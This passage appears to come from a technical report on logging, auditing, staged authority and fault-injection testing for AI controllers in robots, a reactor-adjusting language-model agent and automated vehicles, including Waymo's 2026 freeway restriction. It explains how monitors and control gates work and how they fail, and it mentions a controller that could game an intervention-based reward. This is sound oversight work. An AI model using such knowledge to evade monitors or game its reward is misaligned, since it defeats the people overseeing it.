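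The recorded command has none of these weaknesses, because it is the signal that moved the motors. It shows what happened, but to investigate why, engineers need the exact inputs, model version and settings to rerun the model. If the model requests acceleration with the original image but braking with a more recent one, the delayed image is a likely cause. For the heated reactor's agent, the log should also include every command the gate rejected. The model's explanations are worth keeping as leads, in a field that marks them as the model's own text.

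### Recording duties for vehicles

UN Regulation No. 185, which takes effect in late January 2027 at the earliest, requires automated vehicles to have a data storage system. According to UN News (2026), the system is meant to record safety-relevant data and make them available for oversight.

The March 2026 draft left blank whether images were mandatory. A correction in April, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, made them mandatory from 7 s before a trigger to 7 s after it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) notes that the text put to the vote in June incorporated amendments to the data recording specifications. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the parallel global rules for countries such as the United States received the same image interval.

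GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes draft guidance under which investigators must be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the data are on the vehicle or elsewhere. Without such an interface, investigators may need the manufacturer's private software, and therefore its cooperation, to read a log. According to the same document, the guidance was still due for restructuring in September 2026.

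### Recording duties for other machines in the EU

Two EU laws matter most for robots and industrial plants. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, covers some of a machine's safety decisions and changes to its software.

| Provision | Who must act | What they must record or keep | Minimum period | Applies from |
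|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system | Six months, for logs under its control | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organization using the system | The system's automatic logs | Six months, for logs under its control | The same dates |
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III | Manufacturer | Interventions in the software, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload | 20 January 2027 |
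| Machinery Regulation, Annex III | Manufacturer of certain autonomous machines | Data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems | One year after collection | 20 January 2027 |

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. The 2026 amendments postponed them to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as AI safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity, and to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Negotiators also reconsidered whether AI in machinery should follow the Act directly or only the machinery rules, so a robot maker has to check the amended text before relying on the 2028 date.

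Many AI controllers may fall outside these articles. AI in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the product also needs an outside safety assessment. The warehouse robot relies on a conventional scanner and brakes for protection, so its controller may not qualify as high-risk. The Act's logging articles also do not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

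In the Machinery Regulation, an "intervention" appears to mean someone accessing or changing the software, rather than a filter overriding the AI controller. The one-year rule is more relevant to the sample record. It covers machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that work with varying levels of autonomy, though whether this includes a neural network that stops learning before the robot is sold is debatable. Storing the data, at 315 GB a year for each robot, costs less than a dispute over the definition. National authorities may request these data only to check that the machine meets the Regulation's safety requirements.

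### Privacy and cost

A log detailed enough to reconstruct an accident can also be used to watch people. The warehouse robot's images contain workers' faces, and its record of stops shows who often stands in the aisles. The UN rules on event data recorders avoid much of this problem by excluding the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time. The time is harder to leave out of an automated vehicle's log, because investigators need it to establish whether a person or the system was in control.

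The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers in the United States, objected in February 2026 that the draft global rules gave access to "authorized entities" without defining them or the legal process they must follow. It also objected to making location data available through the car's infotainment screen. These are good reasons to restrict access to the data, but not to record less of it. The draft UN guidance partly follows this approach by letting people in the car check when the automated system was on or off, while restricting access to the exact times.

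On the warehouse robot, the operator could delete images after 30 days unless someone has opened an investigation or the law requires keeping them longer. The operator could also blur faces in the copies engineers use for routine work and log every access to the originals. Managers should not be able to use the images to measure how fast people work, because workers who expect that may start covering the cameras.

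The Alliance also fears that American courts could make manufacturers hand over safety records, and it wants to prevent internal safety analyses from counting as admissions. The analyses may deserve protection, since engineers may otherwise stop writing down their doubts. Recorded commands are different because they are often the only evidence available to an injured person, and they can equally well clear the manufacturer.

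The strength of the objection that logging costs too much depends on what is recorded. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing a year of numerical records costs about $76 a year for each robot, while a year of continuous video would cost about $91,000. The Alliance lists data infrastructure among the main costs of the global rules and warns that the total could burden small manufacturers most. For event-triggered recording, most of the data infrastructure expense probably comes from secure access, testing and staff rather than storage.

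Carmakers raised a similar objection to the burden of faster sampling in ordinary event data recorders. In March 2026 a UN working group still chose 10 samples a second over 2, because regulators wanted the detail for reconstructing accidents. The Cruise crash supports the regulators' choice, because only 0.78 s passed between the pedestrian entering the car's lane and the impact. At 10 samples a second, a recorder would have captured seven or eight samples in that time, instead of the one or two it would have captured at 2 samples a second.

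## Using logs and audit reports to restrict the controller

A log makes a machine safer only if someone acts on it. For the warehouse robot, engineers count the interventions, compare the count with a threshold, review the events behind the count, and then narrow or widen what the AI controller may do. They have to set the threshold before they see the count, because afterwards people can nearly always find an excuse for a bad result.

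Some interventions don't belong in this count, because the safety filter adjusts commands near every wall and some stops are false alarms. In the example below, an intervention is serious if the backup controller or a person had to stop the robot because the AI controller was steering it toward a real obstacle.

### Nine interventions instead of two

Suppose that tests led the company to expect 2 serious interventions per 1,000 hours, and that one robot has 9 in its next 1,000 hours, about two months of 16-hour days. If interventions occur independently and *λ* is the expected number, the chance of *n* or more is

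P(*N* ≥ *n*) = 1 − e^(−*λ*)(1 + *λ* + *λ*²/2! + … + *λ*^(*n*−1)/(*n*−1)!).

With *λ* = 2 and *n* = 9, this probability is about 0.0002, or once in 4,200 such periods. Chance is a poor explanation, so the company limits the robot to 1 m/s and to aisles closed to people until someone has reviewed the events.

The threshold itself can be lower than nine. How low depends on how many needless cuts the company will accept.

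| Serious interventions in 1,000 hours | Chance at the expected rate | Needless alarms per period among 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 5.3% | 5.3 |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 1.7 |
| 7 or more | 0.45% | 0.45 |
| 9 or more | 0.02% | 0.02 |

It is reasonable to review a robot after five interventions in a period and cut its authority after seven, which would cause two or three needless cuts a year in a fleet of 100. The cut should take effect at the seventh intervention, without waiting for the period to end. A robot that needs 9 interventions per 1,000 hours would reach the seventh after about 780 hours on average.

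A threshold of seven is poor at detecting smaller changes. If a robot's rate doubles to 4 per 1,000 hours, it reaches seven in only 11% of periods. Ten robots together should have 20 interventions in 10,000 hours at the normal rate. A threshold of 33 for their combined count gives about as few false alarms as seven does for one robot, but it detects a doubling across the group 88% of the time. The company therefore needs both the individual and combined counts, because the combined count can miss one bad robot. For example, nine interventions on one robot and two on each of the others make 27, which is below the threshold of 33.

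The expected rate is also uncertain. If the company based it on 4 interventions in 2,000 hours of testing, the true rate could be as high as 4.6 per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. At that rate, nine or more interventions would occur in about one period in 22. The robot may therefore be no worse than when it entered service, but the cut is still right because nobody approved the robot to operate with such a high failure rate.

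Interventions also often share a cause. If seven of the nine happened beside a new, shiny rack, the reviewer has found a single problem. The company could close that aisle to the robot and restore its full speed elsewhere.

### Four stages of authority

A controller should start with little authority and gain more as evidence accumulates. The table applies this, with invented figures, to the language-model agent that adjusts the heated reactor.

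| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence for moving up | Trigger for moving down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Recommend a setpoint, which an operator enters | 1,000 recommendations with none dangerous, including ten start-ups | One dangerous recommendation: switch the agent off and investigate |
| Action after approval | Change the setpoint once an operator approves | Another 1,000 proposals with none dangerous, and operators who reject bad proposals planted as a test | One dangerous proposal, whether or not the operator approved it |
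| Bounded action | Choose any setpoint from 148 to 152 °C | At most two serious interventions in 3,150 hours | Count reaches the threshold, or a fault that engineers had fixed returns |
| Wider action | Choose any setpoint from 140 to 160 °C | None: this is the highest stage | The same as for bounded action |

If an agent makes a thousand recommendations and none is dangerous, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of its recommendations are dangerous. An agent that makes a recommendation every five minutes reaches a thousand in only three and a half days, which might all be steady operation. The requirement of ten start-ups is therefore harder to meet and probably more useful.

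The 3,150 hours come from the same kind of calculation. With two interventions in that time, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2 per 1,000 hours. With no interventions, 1,500 hours would be enough for the same confidence.

Evidence from one stage only partly justifies moving to the next. An agent confined to 148–152 °C has never dealt with the consequences of choosing 158 °C. The gate can record which setpoints the agent would have chosen with more freedom, and engineers can look for dangerous ones, but they still don't know how the agent would react as the reactor warmed up. Widening the range in steps, first to 146–154 °C, limits the harm if they misjudge this. A retrained agent should repeat at least some of the stages, since the existing evidence is about its predecessor.

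### Automatic cuts and human decisions

A reduction in the controller's authority can be automatic if it is safe in itself and easy to undo. Lowering the robot's speed cap and narrowing the agent's setpoint range both qualify. The safety computer or the gate should make the change, so that the AI controller cannot prevent it. Some events, such as contact with a person or a failed brake test, should trigger a reduction even if they happen only once. A broken recorder should also trigger one, because the controller's authority depends on its record.

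If the reduction could itself cause problems, a person should decide whether to make it. Taking the agent off the reactor halfway through a start-up may be more dangerous than leaving it on for another hour under supervision. Moving ten agents back to the approval stage at once would send one operator 2,880 requests a day. Halting a fleet of cars may block streets. In these cases, the system should automatically raise an alarm and set a deadline by which a named person must decide.

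Restoring a controller's authority should always require approval from someone outside the team that trains it. Authority should not return automatically after two weeks without incidents. A robot that drives slowly in empty aisles has few chances to fail, so two weeks without incidents is almost no evidence that it can safely do more.

### Why a low count can mislead

The simplest cause of a low intervention count is that the robots worked fewer hours. Two interventions in 400 hours is a rate of 5 per 1,000 hours, which is worse than expected even though a count of two looks usual. The hourly rate can also mislead if the warehouse moves its robots to the night shift, where they meet fewer people and have fewer interventions per hour without driving any better. Interventions per encounter with a person would be a fairer measure.

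A monitor that has stopped detecting obstacles also records few interventions. If dust covers the scanner, the robot may pass dangerously close to people, and the log will show nothing unusual. The company should therefore set a lower threshold for the intervention count as well as an upper one. At an average of 2 interventions per 1,000 hours, the chance of none in 3,000 hours is 0.25%, so the company should inspect a robot that has had none in that time. A technician can place a test object in the robot's path and check that the stop appears in the log.

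The third cause is a change in which events are counted. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, used to require companies to report every disengagement, meaning every time a test driver or the system switched automated driving off. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV dropped this measure at the industry's request because the reports included routine and precautionary disengagements and gave little insight into safety. Companies now report only cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably.

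The old measure mixed trivial events with serious ones, but the new one depends on someone judging that the system malfunctioned. A driver who takes over because the car is heading steadily for a closed lane may not call that a malfunction. The new figures will also be lower than the old ones because the definition changed, so the drop is not evidence of progress. A company that changes its own definition can keep its figures comparable by applying the new definition to its old logs, if it kept them.

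Rewards make these problems worse. If shift supervisors get a bonus for few interventions, the easiest ways to earn it are to leave the stop button alone and to record real obstacles as false alarms. Training creates a similar problem. If each recorded intervention lowers the AI controller's reward, the controller loses no reward when it heads for an obstacle that the scanner misses.

Cutting a robot's authority can also penalize the workers who depend on it, so they may not report problems. Automatic cuts should therefore depend mainly on events that the machine records by itself. A worker's report of a near miss should start a review. If the company offers a bonus, it should be for prompt and complete reports, and an engineer with no stake in the bonus should classify the reports.

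### How public authorities use the same loop

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, some effective immediately and others phased in over the following months. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a system that closely matches the loop for the warehouse robot.

| Step | California's rule |
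|---|---|
| Count | Companies report system failures, immobilized vehicles, hard braking and collisions, along with the miles driven |
| Review | The DMV can demand information about particular incidents, and police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law |
| Narrow | The DMV can restrict fleet size, location, speed or weather |
| Widen | Companies test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to carry the public |

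Miles driven matter as much as the number of incidents, because without them a growing fleet looks more dangerous and a shrinking one safer. The power to impose targeted restrictions is also useful, because a regulator that can only suspend a whole permit may hesitate to act on a problem that affects one type of road.

To move up, a company needs 50,000 test miles in each phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, plus a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. The mileage alone establishes very little. If a car completes 50,000 miles without a serious event, one can be 95% confident only that such events occur less than once in about 17,000 miles. Cruise estimated that a collision like its 2023 crash might recur at most once every 10 million miles, and at that rate 50,000 miles would have a 0.5% chance of including one. The decision therefore has to rest mainly on the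 safety case. Yet companies submit only a description of how their evidence supports it, because the DMV considered the full evidence too technical and voluminous to require.

The rules also require companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and give them access to manual controls. In an emergency, local officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave. A company can lose part or all of its permit if its cars don't comply.

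Federal reporting in the United States focuses on crashes. NHTSA's standing order, as amended in June 2025, requires companies to report a crash if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of it. They must report the most serious crashes within five days and include less serious ones in a monthly report. The order does not cover incidents without a crash, such as a car driving through a group of road workers without touching anyone.

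UN Regulation No. 185 will require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety problems to the authorities. But as SAE pointed out, a manufacturer need not report a stop in an unsafe place as a failure, so a company whose cars kept stopping in tunnels could report no failures. California's count of immobilized vehicles would probably include some of those stops, since it appears to cover driverless cars that a person has to drive away.

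### Waymo's freeway restriction

Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The state barred the cars from freeways a year later.

The first incidents were in Phoenix, where one car drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway roadworks on 11 April 2026 and five more did the same on 19 April. A safety committee inside Waymo restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other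 hazards.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall the software in 3,871 vehicles. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Remote staff could also do more to help a car that had entered one. All driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June. Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June, according to its filing with NHTSA, but *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the restart on 29 July. The earlier date may refer to driving without passengers.

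The problem recurred, with eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The DMV cited three cars that entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the incident to 5 November, but these may be the same three cars that Waymo lists under 9 November.

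The other incident the DMV cited took place on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November, during a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in this manoeuvre, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that crews can work on the road ahead. The Waymo car tried to pass the patrol cars and briefly drove onto the shoulder. An officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down.

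On 11 November the DMV changed both of Waymo's driverless permits, for testing and for public service, to exclude every freeway in the state. The DMV's spokesman told KQED that the freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering active construction zones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* adds that the incidents had continued despite the restrictions and corrective steps introduced after 18 May.

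The order became public on 17 November. Waymo replied that the US 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries, and announced that it had also paused freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated its performance. The pause affected the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Service on ordinary streets continued, at more than half a million trips a week, and Waymo planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

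Two days later Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other, which concerns officers directing traffic by hand, followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer and then briefly lost sight of them. Waymo had finished the update for hand-directed traffic on 6 November but was still working on the one for closed lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

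Before its cars can return to California freeways, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operational design domain. The DMV will review the corrective steps and can keep the restriction if it finds them insufficient, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV has set no date for the cars' return. At the end of November, Rivers reported that Waymo still had no remedy beyond keeping its cars off freeways.

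A limit works only if the car can detect when it applies. Barring all freeways restricts more than the construction zones and one traffic break where the trouble occurred, but the car needs only a map to comply. A ban on entering construction zones would have required the cars to recognize closures, which they had failed to do.

Waymo's best argument against a freeway ban is its overall record, which the company reports as 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A ban also sends its trips onto streets with more crossings and pedestrians, which could make some trips riskier. But the 95% figure is an average over all of Waymo's driving without a human driver, so the risk to the few people who work in closed lanes could still be high.

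The incident counts alone don't show whether the June update helped. There were 13 vehicle incidents on three days in April and May, and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November. Nobody outside Waymo can calculate a rate without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove and how many closures they encountered. The DMV did not need a rate, because Waymo had declared the fault fixed and its cars then repeated it. A controller's authority should therefore be cut at once when a fault recurs after being declared fixed, even if the count is low.

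Something similar may have happened with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo's December 2025 recall of software that let a car stop for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The cars already had the update by then. Claims Journal reports that in November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, since most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had deployed it.

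In both cases the company released a fix and continued or resumed operation before the fix had been shown to work on the road. Waymo handled a recall over flooding more cautiously, tightening its weather restrictions and updating its maps while the remedy was still in development, according to a letter from NHTSA. Such restrictions should stay in place until the fix has passed tests in the conditions that caused the fault, with a safety driver if necessary.

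### What an independent audit adds

When a company reports its own incidents, it defines what an incident is, counts the incidents and decides how to describe them. Its reports can leave out important facts. In 2023, for example, Cruise's first reports to California officials omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. An auditor can check the company's definitions, counts and descriptions against evidence that the company did not select.

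One way to estimate the total number of incidents is to compare the company's list with outside sources. Suppose police notices, complaints and online videos reveal 20 incidents in three months, and 15 of them are among the 60 that the company reported. The company then seems to report about three-quarters of incidents, so the true total is probably near 60 ÷ 0.75 = 80. This estimate assumes that the two lists are independent. Serious incidents are more likely to appear on both, so 80 is probably too low.

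An auditor can also recalculate the rates from raw logs, after checking the logs against the hashes on an outside server. The auditor can compare old versions of the rules to see whether anyone changed a threshold or a definition after a bad month, and can place a test object in front of a robot to see whether its monitor still works. The auditor has to choose which days and machines to examine, preferably without notice, because a company could choose the ones with the best results.

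Audits of a safety management system, which UN Regulation No. 185 requires, establish only that a company has procedures for investigating incidents and that people follow them. A company can pass and still have cars that enter closed lanes, if its procedures lead to fixes that don't work. An auditor of the Waymo case would also need to get a list of freeway roadworks from the state and check the logs to see what each car did when it reached one. This would supply the missing count of how often cars reached roadworks, which is needed to calculate a failure rate, and would include incidents that nobody filmed.

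Most auditors depend on the company for their fees and access, and a yearly audit comes too late for a fault that develops within a week. Auditors are less dependent if a regulator or insurer appoints them, and automatic thresholds that keep working between audits reduce the delay. The auditor's report should go directly to whoever can restrict the controller, because managers whose fleet would shrink have a reason to soften it if they receive it first.

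## Testing the limits and the fallback

A low intervention count can mean that the AI controller works well or that its protection has stopped working. To find out which, engineers have to test the limits, monitors and backup controller directly. A sensible test programme has five stages, with later stages checking assumptions made in earlier ones.

| Stage | What engineers test | Pass criterion for the warehouse robot |
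|---|---|---|
| Proof or exhaustive check | Stopping rule, limits and switching logic | The right output for every possible input |
| Simulation | The whole robot with its AI controller | No collision in 3,000 varied runs |
| Fault injection | Monitors and fallback | A safe stop within the calculated distance after every fault |
| Trials on the real robot | Brakes, delay and stop circuits | The worst measurement is within the figures the proof assumes |
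| Repeat tests in service | The same parts as they age | Scanner and brakes pass at the start of every day |

### Proof and simulation

Under its stopping rule, the robot must stop when the free distance falls below the stopping distance plus 0.2 m. If the software measures distance in whole centimetres up to 10 m, and speed in whole centimetres per second, the rule has about 200,000 possible inputs. A computer can check them all in under a second. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, so nobody can check a camera-based neural network this way.

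*Design for Validation*, by Johnson and Butler, argues that formal proof is practical only if engineers design the system for it. Reliability analysis likewise needs a system with few parts that interact in simple ways. Route planning and other conveniences therefore don't belong in the protective software.

A proof also depends on its assumptions. In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues built a fallback for ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, from safety proofs. The fallback waits until the last moment when a provably safe manoeuvre is still available. Its guarantee is weaker if an aircraft moves in a way the model excludes. For the warehouse robot, the assumptions include braking of at least 2 m/s² and a delay of at most 0.25 s, and trials on the real machine have to confirm both.

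Simulation tests what the proof leaves out, especially the AI controller. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu simulated an aircraft that a neural network steers along the centre of a runway. About half of the runs passed when the aircraft had to stay within 40 feet of the centre line. Runs that started left of the line did much better than those that started right of it, which suggests a gap in the training data or a badly placed camera.

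In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann report that each run took about three minutes, so their software picks new starting conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe results. This finds weaknesses quickly, but the failure rate in such runs is a poor estimate of the rate in service, where difficult conditions are rarer. The 3,000 runs in the table have to be a separate set, in which each condition appears as often as it does in the warehouse.

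Complete test coverage does not guarantee that a system will pass. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) reports tests that covered every hazard and parameter range on its list, yet the evasive manoeuvre avoided only 81% of collisions.

### Injecting faults

In fault injection, engineers cause a fault on purpose and check how the system responds. Tsai and Hariri define each fault by its type, trigger, duration, severity and expected hazard. *FailBench*, the test system in *Failing Gracefully* (2026), can shut down a robot's motors, add noise or drift to its sensor readings, disable its gripper and delay its commands.

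The sheet below is for the warehouse robot, fully loaded and driving at 2 m/s toward a foam barrier. Engineers measure distances from the robot's position when the fault starts, and they run each test 30 times.

| Fault | How to inject it | Evidence that it took effect | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen scanner | Repeat the last scan | Readings stay constant while the wheels turn | Stops within 1.7 m |
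| Late command | Hold back the AI controller's commands for 1 s | The drives receive no new command | Stops within 1.8 m |
| Lost power | Open the battery switch | Voltage falls to zero | Stops within 1.5 m |
| Drive ignores braking | Block the command to slow down | Speed stays at 2 m/s for 0.1 s | Stops within 1.7 m |
| Wrong map | Mark an open aisle as closed to people | The robot's map contains the change | Keeps the lower speed limit, because the gate switches show open |
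| Altered limits | Change one digit of the stored braking figure | The file differs from the approved copy | Does not start |

The limit for the frozen scanner allows 0.2 m for the monitor to detect the fault, plus the usual 1.5 m. When the command is late, the robot travels 0.3 m before its last command expires.

The third column matters because a fault that never reaches the controller looks like a pass. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, injected faults into two learned controllers for simulated robot arms. They obtained valid evidence for 63 of 74 combinations of task, controller and fault. In 82 valid runs the robot completed its task despite breaking a safety rule, so task success cannot serve as the pass criterion. Their method led to safety problems about as often as randomly chosen valid faults did, but its coverage was more systematic and its records were better.

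Frozen sensors need their own test. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of black and frozen camera images on two vision-language-action models. When one of them, GR00T, controlled a simulated arm, the arm exceeded a joint speed limit in 3.3% of runs with a black wrist-camera image and in 82% with a frozen one. For about a second after the wrist image froze, the commands closely matched those in a normal run. After two and a half seconds, they were almost unrelated to the normal commands, so a one-second test would have missed the problem.

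Suh and colleagues also tried one model, π0.5, on a real arm, with ten trials per condition. It completed nine trials when the camera overlooking the scene went black and five when that camera froze. In two of the nine successes, the arm touched something it should have avoided. Frozen images had brought the arm's joints closer to their limits in simulation but did not do so consistently on the real arm, so the simulated percentages may not carry over to other machines.

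Some faults take minutes to cause trouble. In *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), a simulated vehicle tolerated a delayed pedal sensor for the first 120 s, but its engine speed became unacceptable between 175 and 375 s. The tests also combined this kind of delay with a second sensor stuck at one value, because a system that survives each fault alone may fail when both occur.

*FaultGene* (2026) uses a language model to prepare fault tests that run on real driving hardware connected to a simulated road. Preparation takes 10 minutes per fault type, compared with an estimated 12 hours by hand.

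The test sheet for a car should also specify where it may stop, because a fallback stop can block traffic and emergency crews (*When Stopping Fails*, 2026).

### Trials on the real machine

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives a good model for trials on the real machine. Its plan is to press the emergency stop while the robot walks, cut its communications while it moves, and reset and restart it repeatedly, with 20 to 30 trials of each. Engineers match the electrical logs to high-speed video on a shared clock to split the response time into stages.

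Suppose the warehouse robot stops in 2.1 m instead of 1.5 m. The extra 0.6 m could come from a computer that responds 0.3 s late or from brakes that slow the robot at only 1.25 m/s², and these faults need different repairs.

Thirty successful stops show only that the true chance of failure is probably below 10%. These trials are good for measuring distances and delays, but they establish little about reliability.

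### How much testing reliability takes

After *n* hours without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n* per hour, the general rule behind the earlier calculation for SIL 3. To show that the rate is below one dangerous failure per million hours, a system must therefore run for about 3 million hours without one, which would take a fleet of 100 robots six years if each worked 5,000 hours a year. A single failure in that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

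The hours also have to be reasonably independent. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that an agent's repeated actions on the same resource are correlated, so the formula gives a minimum. A thousand hours in one empty aisle provide much less evidence than a thousand hours across the warehouse.

Cars need even more evidence. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates that showing a failure rate half the human baseline takes about 844 million miles without a failure, including a safety factor of two. Waymo was driving four million miles a week in early 2026. At that rate the test would take about four years, and the software would change many times before it finished.

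Finding and fixing faults does not avoid the problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software whose probability of failure in a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. They extrapolated from test data for a program whose failure rate had dropped with each repair. To meet that limit, the program would have needed 23 repairs, and finding the last fault alone would have taken 340,000 years.

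The better solution is to put most of the burden on a simple protective layer. Suppose the target is again one accident per million hours. The company can divide it into two claims:

- The AI controller makes fewer than one dangerous error per 1,000 hours.
- The protective layer fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000.

Testing the first claim takes 3,000 hours in which the controller makes no dangerous error. Testing the second takes 3,000 demands on the protective layer without a failure, a figure that also appears in the tables of *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*. At one demand a minute, the second test lasts 50 hours. Together the two tests replace 3 million hours of testing, although the confidence that both claims are true may be only 90%. The results can be combined this way only if the protective layer is no more likely to fail when the controller does.

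### Repeat tests in service

Like the spare steering unit discussed earlier, a trip can fail unnoticed between tests. If these failures occur at a rate *λ*, the chance that the trip has failed by time *t* after a test is about *λt*. This chance rises from zero to *λT* over a test interval *T*, so its average is *λT*/2. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* defines the probability of failure on demand as this average.

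If a safety function has one undetected dangerous failure per million hours, yearly tests give an average probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁶ × 8,760/2, or about 0.0044. Monthly tests reduce it to about 0.00037, which moves the same hardware from the SIL 2 range to the SIL 3 range.

This gain is smaller if operators bypass the trip during tests while the plant keeps running. A one-hour bypass in each monthly test makes the trip unavailable for 1/730 of the time, or 0.0014, nearly four times the 0.00037 from hidden failures. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* counts such planned downtime separately. With these figures, the best test interval is about two months. Stopping the plant for each test avoids the problem.

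Tests also miss some failures. Sending a false high-temperature signal to the trip's computer tests the computer and the valve, but doesn't reveal a sensor buried under deposits. If one failure in ten is of this kind and persists for ten years, these failures alone add an average of 0.0044 to the probability that the trip fails when needed, however often the test is repeated. A good test heats the sensor itself and checks that the valve closes.

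Engineers can also use service records to judge a monitor, if the records are detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a log of 50,000 decisions with four errors, which could be needless stops or missed dangers. They show that if the log doesn't distinguish between the two, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A safe outcome after the monitor brakes also doesn't show that braking was necessary, because the car might have been safe anyway. Engineers have to replay the situation in simulation without the braking to find out.

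### When protection fails together with the controller

A common-cause failure disables several parts at once, so it can make two trips much more likely to fail together. With yearly tests, each trip fails on 0.44% of demands. If the trips fail independently, both fail on about (*λT*)²/3 of demands, or 1 in 39,000.

Now suppose that 5% of each trip's failures have a cause that disables both trips. These shared failures contribute 0.05 × *λT*/2, or 0.00022, and the total risk becomes about 1 in 4,100. Nine-tenths of that risk comes from the shared 5%. Adding a third trip of the same kind would reduce the risk by only a tenth, while halving the shared 5% would reduce it by almost half. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) provides values for this percentage and checklists, both based on operating experience.

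A monitor for an AI controller can share much more than 5% of its failures:

| What both share | A fault that defeats both |
|---|---|
| Sensor | A frozen image hides a person from the controller and the monitor |
| Map | Both treat a busy aisle as closed to people |
| Power | One voltage drop crashes both computers |
| Training data | Neither network has learned to recognize someone in a wheelchair |

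Writing the monitor's software separately gives limited protection, because separately written programs can still fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

Testing can rarely show whether reliable systems fail independently. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Joint failures are then about 1,000 times as frequent as they would be if the versions failed independently, but a century of testing would probably not produce one. Engineers therefore have to remove shared parts from the design and inject the shared faults that are still possible, for example by cutting a power supply that feeds both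 computers.

### Defects in drone fallbacks

Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)Possible*, found 105 previously unknown flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source autopilots for drones. AI agents read the code, suggested possible flaws, tested them in a simulator and analyzed the logs. Human experts then checked every reported flaw. Several of those in PX4 affected limits or fallbacks:

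- After a pause command, the drone could switch to its hold mode but keep flying toward the next waypoint.
- The return-home fallback could fly the drone into a no-fly zone if someone had moved the home point there.
- In a narrow gap between two no-fly zones, recovery from one could push the drone into the other, back and forth.
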